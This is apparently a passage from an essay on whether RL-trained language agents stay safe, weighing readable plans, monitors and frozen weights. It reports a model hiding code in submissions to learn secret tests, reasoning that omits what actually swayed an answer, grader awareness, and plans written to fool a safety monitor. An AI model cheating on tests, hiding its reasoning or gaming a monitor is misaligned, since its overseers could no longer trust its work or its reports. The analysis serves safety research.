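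Agents that browse or operate computers now commonly get supervised training first, then RL on the acting task. OpenAI said in January 2025 that supervised learning taught its computer-using agent Operator to read screens and click accurately, and that RL then taught it to reason, correct errors and adapt to surprises. *CUA-Master* follows the same order. Some agents, such as *BrowserAgent*, stop at supervised training. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, lists supervised fine-tuning, training on human preferences and RL with automatically checkable rewards as the three methods for making a pretrained model useful.

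RL changed how *SciLENS* (2026), an agent that finds scientific evidence, searched, whereas most episodes in the RL stage of OpenAI's WebGPT involved no browsing. The RL stage of *SciLENS* lasted 1,200 steps, with a reward based on written rubrics, and the score climbed steeply before leveling off near 80. The number of tool calls per question started at about 48 and dipped early on, as the model learned to drop redundant calls.

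The first premise is still true of the systems of 2022, but it describes few of the agents that people use today. It is also harder to satisfy now, because a model that a developer only prompts may already have learned to act through RL. For example, Højmark and colleagues mention that the evaluation organization METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a ReAct program and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested that way. The model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out about the secret tests. The loop of thoughts and actions therefore can't alone have been what made ReAct on PaLM safe.

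### Readable plans and frozen weights

Part of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's case still holds after the change in training. Developers can give an agent its goal in plain language, and a frozen model can't learn anything between steps except through text. The agent's plans are also in text, though that helps only if the text reflects what drives the behavior.

The evidence on whether a model's written thoughts show why it acts is mixed. Editing ReAct's thoughts changed what PaLM did. But Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini themselves discuss an experiment in which GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 let a hint in the prompt sway their answers, then gave reasons that never mentioned it. They could not reproduce this with GPT-4, and they expect agents to receive unbiased prompts. More recent models can have relevant thoughts that they don't write down. A monitor that reads Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found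 signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled RL episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading.

RL can also make the text itself harder to read. Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, proves that RL with checkable rewards lets a model's written reasoning drift without limit into unusual or seemingly nonsensical language, whereas supervised fine-tuning does not. In Koller's experiments, the drift appeared when RL taught kinds of reasoning that could not be elicited from the base model. Koller also proves that limiting the drift limits the expected reward. These results support a narrower version of the safety argument, since an agent that uses only what it learned in pretraining is more likely to keep writing in ordinary language.

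Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also propose a safeguard that could work with any language agent. A trusted model such as GPT-4 would grade each plan for effectiveness and danger, and the program would block any plan that failed. But Højmark and colleagues count such a monitor as a grader too. A reward-seeking model might write plans to get good grades from the monitor, so the check would be less reliable for a model that had learned through RL to look for what graders score highly.
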